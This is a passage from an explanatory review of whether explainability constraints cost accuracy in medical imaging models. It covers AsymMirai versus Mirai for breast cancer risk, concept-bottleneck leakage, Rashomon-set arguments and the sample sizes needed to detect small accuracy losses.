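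Studies of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina at the back of the eye, come closer to separating the two effects. The early signs are tiny bleeds and swellings of the blood vessels, so the disease suits BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of an image.

In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) trained BagNet with a penalty that pushes most patches' evidence to zero, and found that classification accuracy stayed good. The remaining patches give a doctor a short list of places to check.

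Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed up with a larger test in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*. They trained the interpretable network on 34,350 retinal photographs. Its AUC was 0.904 on test photographs from the same collection, and it performed similarly on ten outside datasets. An ordinary deep network did about equally well. When ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs, 96% of the regions that the interpretable network highlighted as strong evidence contained a lesion.

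The researchers then compared doctors' screening without AI, with the network's prediction alone, and with both the prediction and the highlighted regions. The highlighted regions made screening faster and improved accuracy on difficult cases. Because doctors also screened with the prediction alone, this is better evidence than the EEG study that the explanation itself can help. Highlighting also suits this disease, since a doctor can confirm a highlighted bleed by looking at it.

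### AsymMirai, a simpler version of a black box

Mirai, a black-box network trained on images from 56,786 patients, uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. To find out what its predictions depend on, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (*AsymMirai*, 2024) replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, so that the two matched. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for women with lesions that required action.

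This suggests that Mirai depends heavily on differences between the left and right breast. But no real patient's breasts are perfectly symmetrical, so the experiment, like a deletion test, relies on the model's response to unfamiliar inputs.

Donnelly and colleagues then built AsymMirai, which uses only these differences. It keeps the part of Mirai that converts each mammogram into a grid of numbers, and replaces the rest with a comparison. A screening examination includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. For each view, AsymMirai calculates a weighted difference d between the left and right breast at every location and takes the largest. The score is the average over the two views:

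score = ½ · (max d from above + max d at an angle).

A doctor can therefore see exactly which area produced the score, and so where the breasts differ. But doctors can't see how the first part of the network turns tissue into numbers, so they can't tell what the difference is.

The researchers tested both models on 16,314 patients from Emory University's EMBED collection, of whom 5,419 had enough follow-up for the five-year predictions. The table gives AUCs.

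| Patients | AsymMirai, 1 year | Mirai, 1 year | AsymMirai, 5 years | Mirai, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Under 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 50 to 70 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Over 70 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| African American | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Both models predict future cancer, and Donnelly and colleagues stress that neither is intended for diagnosis. They consider the one-year figures debatable because some of those cancers may already have been present at the time of the scan.

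They describe the loss as slight and point out that the two models' confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same patients, and the paired tests show a significant difference at every horizon (P = 0.002 for one year and below 0.001 for the others). An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so at five years Mirai is 0.21 better than chance and AsymMirai is 0.16 better. The simpler model therefore loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over chance.

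The comparison probably also favors AsymMirai, because it was trained on other patients from EMBED, while Mirai was trained on data from elsewhere. The simpler design might have lost more accuracy if neither model had been trained on data from that hospital.

Compared with Mirai, the simpler model loses more accuracy for African American women (0.09 at one year and 0.07 at five years) than for white women (0.05 and 0.04). Mirai was already less accurate for African American women, who contributed under 4% of its training data.

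### Does AsymMirai explain Mirai?

AsymMirai also works as a surrogate for Mirai, but not a very close one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.68 to 0.70 with Mirai's, so a straight-line fit accounts for just under half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Left-right differences are clearly important to Mirai's predictions, but a doctor could not rely on AsymMirai's heat map to explain a particular Mirai score. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain Mirai's prediction when the two models disagree.

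The heat map is more useful for checking AsymMirai's own predictions. Donnelly and colleagues show three women without cancer whom AsymMirai scored as moderate or high risk. The first woman's breast implant was missing from one of the images, the technician had positioned the second woman's breast badly, and the model had responded to harmless calcium deposits in the third. Mirai gave the first woman a low score but made the same mistake with the other two, and it provided nothing that would have alerted a doctor.

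Another check is to compare explanations from successive years. In 183 patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same place as in the previous examination, its three-year AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for all patients. But this group is unusual. Most of these women's breasts had hardly changed, and only 0.9% of the wider group with stable explanations developed cancer. The researchers also seem to have chosen their definition of "nearly the same place" after seeing where the AUC rose. The five-year result for such patients is based on only five examinations followed by cancer.

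### Later tests and other hospitals

Later results are less favourable to AsymMirai. Ding, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SideAge-RiskNet*, tested both models on 4,480 examinations from EMBED and 248 from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. They also used EMBED to train a new black box that takes clinical information as well as images. The table gives AUCs, and those in the first two columns are averages over the five yearly horizons.

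| Model | EMBED, average | Cedars-Sinai, average | Cedars-Sinai, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymMirai | 0.657 | 0.587 | 0.531 |
| Mirai | 0.740 | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| New black box, images and clinical data | 0.816 | 0.726 | 0.676 |

On EMBED, AsymMirai scored 0.083 below Mirai, a larger gap than in the original study. Ding and colleagues excluded cancers diagnosed within 30 days of the scan, which may partly explain the larger gap. At Cedars-Sinai, AsymMirai's five-year predictions were barely better than chance. This result is imprecise because it comes from only 248 examinations, but AsymMirai scored below Mirai at every prediction horizon on both datasets.

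The average gap between AsymMirai and the new black box is even larger, at 0.14 to 0.16. Explainability doesn't account for all of that gap, because the new model has more information about each patient and Ding and colleagues trained it for this purpose. But a hospital choosing a model today would have to give up roughly that much accuracy to get AsymMirai's heat map.

Mirai does not always perform well at new hospitals either. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index of 0.63 in Mexican women, and only 0.55 for images from one manufacturer's machines. The C-index resembles AUC but takes account of when each cancer appeared. A constrained model's poor result on outside data can therefore be blamed on the constraint only if an unconstrained model did better on the same patients.

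A better image network can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model, a large network that can be adapted to many tasks, on 821,326 mammograms and the radiologists' reports that accompanied many of them. They rebuilt AsymMirai with this model in place of Mirai's image network, keeping the left-right comparison. On patients from Boston Medical Center, the new version's AUC was about 26% to 36% higher than the original's, depending on the horizon. Since no AUC can exceed 1, the original's must have been below 0.8 at every horizon.

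However, Donnelly and colleagues had trained the original AsymMirai on EMBED, while Ghosh and colleagues had trained both the foundation model and the new comparison step on other patients from the Boston hospital. Ghosh and colleagues also trained the new version to imitate Mirai's risk scores. The improvement therefore combines the effects of a stronger image network, local data and a different way of training.

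They also rebuilt the black box, Mirai, on the same foundation model, but this did not make it more accurate on these patients (its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the original). AsymMirai's large gain suggests that its weakness in Boston came at least partly from its inputs and training, not only from the left-right comparison.

How accurate an explainable network looks could also depend on which foundation model it is compared with. When Ghosh and colleagues adapted their model to tell suspicious mammograms from normal ones in a Vietnamese collection, it reached an AUC of 0.93. The image network of MedGemma, Google's general medical model, reached 0.79.

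Ghosh and colleagues also offer a new kind of explanation for the rebuilt models. They break the image network's output into 16,384 patterns, estimate each pattern's Shapley value from 100 random orders, and match the most important patterns to sentences in the radiologist's report. A doctor can learn more from this than from a heat map, but it is still a post-hoc explanation and has the same weaknesses that Shapley values have elsewhere.

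### Results by type of constraint

The table compares each constrained network with an unconstrained one tested in the same study. For knee X-rays, a lower score is better.

| Constraint | Task | Measure | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Severity of knee arthritis (2020) | Typical error | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Concept bottleneck, 5 findings | Skin lesions (2026) | Accuracy | 72.8% | 79.4% |
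| Concept bottleneck, 5 to 30 findings | Skin lesions (2026) | Mean accuracy | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| Prototypes | Edges of breast masses (2021) | Accuracy | No loss observed | – |
| Prototypes | EEG patterns (2024) | AUC | 0.80 to 0.96 | Significantly lower |
| Patch evidence | Diabetic retinopathy (2025) | AUC | 0.904 | About equal |
| Left-right comparison | Breast cancer within 5 years, EMBED (2024) | AUC | 0.66 | 0.71 |
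| Left-right comparison | Breast cancer within 1 to 5 years, EMBED (2026) | Mean AUC | 0.657 | 0.740 |
| Left-right comparison | Breast cancer within 1 to 5 years, Cedars-Sinai (2026) | Mean AUC | 0.587 | 0.647 |

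## What decides how much accuracy an explainability constraint costs

Explainability constraints have lowered accuracy by several points on skin lesions but caused no measurable loss on retinal photographs. On knee X-rays, the constrained networks made slightly smaller errors. These results are compatible because a constraint affects a model's error in two opposite ways, which *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) separates.

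### Two kinds of error

Dziugaite and colleagues treat explainability as a limit on which models training may choose. H is the set of all models under consideration, and H_I is the smaller set of those that people accept as explainable. A model's risk R is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. For the model that training chooses from H,

R(chosen model) = R\*(H) + [R(chosen model) − R\*(H)],

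where R\*(H) is the lowest risk of any model in H. This first term is the *approximation error*. The bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because training uses a limited number of cases and partly fits their chance patterns.

Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best explainable model cannot beat the best model overall. The constraint therefore raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns. The upper limit on estimation error is proportional to

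√[(d + log(1/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of training cases, 1 − δ is the probability that the limit holds, and d is the largest number of cases that the models in the set can classify in every possible way. When m is far larger than d, there is little estimation error left to save, so a constraint can hardly help and may hurt. With fewer cases, the saving can outweigh the loss.

The same trade-off applies to squared error, so the infection example can show all three outcomes. Suppose the true risk is 0.1, plus an extra J if a patient has both fever and cough. The hospital has equal numbers of patients with each combination of signs. The unconstrained model uses the average outcome in each of the four groups, and the additive model uses the best-fitting sum. The table gives the expected squared difference between estimated and true risks.

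| Joint effect J | Patients | Unconstrained model | Additive model: approximation | Additive model: estimation | Additive model: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0225 | 0.0004 | 0.0229 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.0039 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |

The constraint greatly reduces accuracy in the first row, makes no difference in the second and improves accuracy in the third. The prototype network for mammograms is probably most like the third row, since it was trained on only 484 patients.

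A constraint can also reduce accuracy because the best explainable model is hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of findings that must be present or absent. Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no known algorithm always finds it quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. An equivalent rule is easy to find if it can be a long list of three-part conditions, but with 22 yes-or-no findings there are (2 × 22)³ = 85,184 possible conditions, so the result could be unreadable. Finding the best small decision tree can also be slow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), an algorithm that searches for one took up to about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method.

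How much accuracy is lost also depends on which features the constraint restricts. Suppose a hospital requires that a model's predicted risk never fall as the white-cell count rises. A model can always meet this requirement by ignoring the count, so the best constrained model is at least as accurate as the best model without the count. In the infection records, the count adds nothing once fever is known, so the requirement does not reduce accuracy. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) criticises studies that report the accuracy lost to such constraints but not how much the restricted features matter. In predictions of loan default, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that well-chosen requirements of this kind preserved accuracy and sometimes improved it.

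### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin's claim that no general trade-off exists has become more specific since 2018. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that very short models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular data problems with noisy outcomes, where two patients with identical records can fare differently.

The argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four accounts of a murder conflict. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all models f that satisfy

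L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with loan records that have 23 features. Seven kinds of model predicted defaults with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and each figure varied by about two points between test groups. A readable additive model scored highest, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. The models also relied on different features. Scrambling an external risk score raised the boosted trees' error by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

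A large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models if every complex model has a simple one close to it. If models are points in space and each has a simple model within a distance δ, any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. Balls that don't overlap contain different simple models, so the set has at least as many simple, accurate models as the number of such balls that fit inside it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore treats a large Rashomon set as a certificate that such models exist, under suitable assumptions.

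Semenova and colleagues explain why noise tends to produce this situation. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and clerks then misrecord 20% of the diagnoses at random. The model now appears wrong for 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of patients. The variance of its error on a single patient rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so its training error becomes a less reliable guide to how it will perform on new patients. Complex models overfit, and the analyst notices this on validation data and switches to a simpler family, such as shallower trees. In that family, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues observed this last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

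Whether an analyst switches to a simpler model depends on the amount of data as well as the noise. Simple models may match any complex model a hospital can train on data from 1,000 patients, but may fall behind once it has data from a million.

The argument also does not apply to surrogates, because a black box's outputs contain no noise. The same input always gives the same output. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off when a simple model imitates a complex one, but not when it predicts noisy outcomes. A short formula might predict a disease as well as a network does, even if no short formula can reproduce the network's answers.

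*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several very different kinds of model to find out whether a simple one is likely to suffice. If they all perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model probably exists.

### Features that nobody has named

This reasoning is less reassuring for images. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in computer vision, which she regards as a different kind of problem because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin and Carlson (2019) similarly write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that most methods perform alike on inputs that mean something by themselves, such as age or blood pressure, but not on raw pixels or sound recordings.

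Medical images belong partly to each group, because their inputs are raw pixels but the outcomes can be very noisy. Mirai predicts breast cancer within five years only moderately well, but the simpler AsymMirai did worse. So noise alone does not guarantee that a simple model will do as well as a complex one. The simple family must also contain close approximations to the complex models. AsymMirai compares the left and right breasts, so it cannot represent a warning sign that is equally strong in both, such as dense tissue.

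A concept bottleneck has the same weakness if its list of findings is incomplete. A subtle disease may have a visible sign that no radiologist has named. An unconstrained network could learn to use that sign, but a bottleneck that strictly passes on only the listed findings could not.

Rudin argues that a transparent model might find the same "hidden patterns" as a black box if its designers make it flexible enough. An additive model did find the asthma pattern in pneumonia, but it had asthma as an input. With images, the designers must first decide what the readable units are. Letting the network learn its own concepts avoids that choice, but *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) finds that such networks are especially prone to lose accuracy, mainly because of the heavy penalties that keep their concepts readable.

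*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, that interpretable language models can match equivalent opaque ones, and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design. This is evidence that some constraints exclude no useful models, but it is not evidence that the same is true of a fixed list of clinical findings.

Even a small average loss in accuracy may fall mainly on difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared readable rules with boosted trees for decisions about donated kidneys. When both rule-based models certified a decision, losses from errors were about 5% higher than with the boosted trees. When only one did, they were 20% to 28% higher. Those kidneys made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of the added losses.

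### When the constraint does not bind

A constrained network can also keep its accuracy because the constraint does not really restrict it. Suppose a bottleneck detects coughs in sound recordings, and some recordings also contain a lung crackle that is not on the list of findings. With joint training, the network can learn to score a cough 0.8 without the crackle and 0.9 with it. A doctor would read both scores as "cough present", but the part of the network that makes the diagnosis can treat 0.9 as a sign of higher risk. Researchers call this *leakage*, meaning that the concept scores carry diagnostic information that their names do not express.

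Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage in networks that identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour. When they gave a classifier the attributes that a person had recorded for each photograph, it named the right species only 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used bottlenecks exceed 70%. A network could exceed 37.5% without leakage, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels cannot express degrees. Still, the gap makes it doubtful that the attributes alone explain the networks' accuracy.

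The usual training labels make leakage easy. They assign the same attributes to every photograph of a species, even when a wing or tail is hidden. They agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore predict these labels perfectly just by recognising the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested whether the predictions depended only on the attribute scores. The concept embedding model, a popular variant of the bottleneck, also passes on a list of internal numbers for each attribute. It identified 76.9% of the birds, but a classifier that received only its scores identified 69.7%, so some of its accuracy came from numbers that a user would not see. For an ordinary bottleneck, the figures were 72.6% and 69.0%, although differences in training may explain that smaller gap.

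To find out how species information enters the scores, they varied how much of the image each score could depend on. The last column shows how often a classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

| Image area behind each score | Training | Attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Attributes only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | Attributes only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
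| 17-pixel patch | Attributes only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | Attributes only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33-pixel patch | Attributes and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Most of the species information in the first row seems to have come from beyond a small patch of the image. Some of it may have been legitimate, since a small patch cannot show the shape of a wing. The networks also differed in other ways. The last row is clearer evidence of leakage, because its network identified species better than the same network trained only on attributes but got far more attributes wrong.

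Hiding the evidence gave a similar result. When the researchers blurred the body part that an attribute describes, the concept embedding model's score for that attribute fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the drop from blurring a random area. Yet its species prediction changed in 19.4% of these tests. A network restricted to small patches still often used the bird's head to score attributes of the wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species.

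None of this was measured on medical images, and the amount of leakage will differ between diseases. Leakage looks less worrying for knee X-rays. Correcting a few findings reduced the errors of Koh and colleagues' networks, so the recorded findings carry plenty of information about the arthritis grade. Their independently trained network was as accurate as the ordinary network, even though its second part never saw predicted scores in training and so could not learn a hidden code. Leakage is more of a concern for skin lesions, because Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' network diagnosed most of them correctly despite detecting the findings poorly.

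A medical study could run the same checks by reporting how well the recorded findings predict the diagnosis, how well the network's finding scores alone predict it, and whether a score drops when the relevant part of the scan is hidden. The labels should describe what is visible in each scan, not what is typical of the disease. Otherwise a network could report a "spiky edge" only because it had recognised cancer.

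Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument that a model with an incomplete list of findings may need some leakage to be accurate. A hospital could reasonably accept that leakage, but its doctors should not then treat the listed findings as the whole reason for a diagnosis.

### Faults in the comparisons

A comparison can mislead if one of the models is weak. Rudin objects to judging interpretable models by comparing CART, a 1984 method that builds a decision tree one question at a time, with a modern deep network. Newer algorithms choose all the questions together and often find smaller, more accurate trees. Rudin and Carlson also warn that differences in how carefully researchers tune two models can be larger than the differences between the methods, so a constrained network may match a black box only because nobody tuned the black box well.

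Designers of explainable networks also often give them extra information. A concept bottleneck learns from labelled findings as well as diagnoses, while a black box usually learns from diagnoses alone. Many of the medical systems that Hou and colleagues reviewed also use features designed by experts. One combined a network's own features with 1,967 hand-designed measurements from CT scans to predict how lung cancer would respond to treatment. If such a system is more accurate than a black box, the extra information may be the reason. A fairer test would train the black box to predict the same findings but let it use anything else in the image for the diagnosis.

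The published results are probably also skewed in favour of explainable networks, because researchers who invent one have little reason to publish it if it is much less accurate. Rudin recalls that papers on new algorithms used to be full of tiny improvements that specialists distrusted, because researchers could prepare the data differently for some methods or repeat an experiment until it gave the desired result. Researchers can hide a small loss of accuracy in the same ways. Reviews may add to the skew by selecting among published studies. Le and colleagues, for example, analysed classification studies in depth only if they had appeared in a leading journal or at a leading conference.

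### How many cases a test needs

Many studies also test too few patients to detect a small loss. When two models diagnose the same patients, the difference in accuracy depends only on the patients whom only one model diagnoses correctly. If only the black box is right for 3% of patients and only the constrained network is right for 2%, the true difference is one percentage point.

Score each patient +1 if only the black box is right, −1 if only the constrained network is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01 and its variance per patient is about 0.05, so with n patients the standard error is √(0.05/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This requires

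n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900 patients.

If exactly one of the two models were right for 10% of patients instead of 5%, a study would need twice as many patients to detect a one-point loss in accuracy. At 5%, a study of 300 patients would have about a 12% chance of detecting that loss. If both models got the same number of those 300 patients right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would run from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 2.5.

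"No significant difference" in a few hundred patients is therefore not evidence that two models are equally accurate. To show that a constraint lowers accuracy by less than one point, researchers would have to set that limit in advance and test enough patients for the confidence interval to exclude a larger loss. If the models are equally accurate and the other assumptions stay the same, an 80% chance of success also requires about 3,900 patients. The two patient-record datasets used to test MEDIC on diagnosis had 926 patients between them.
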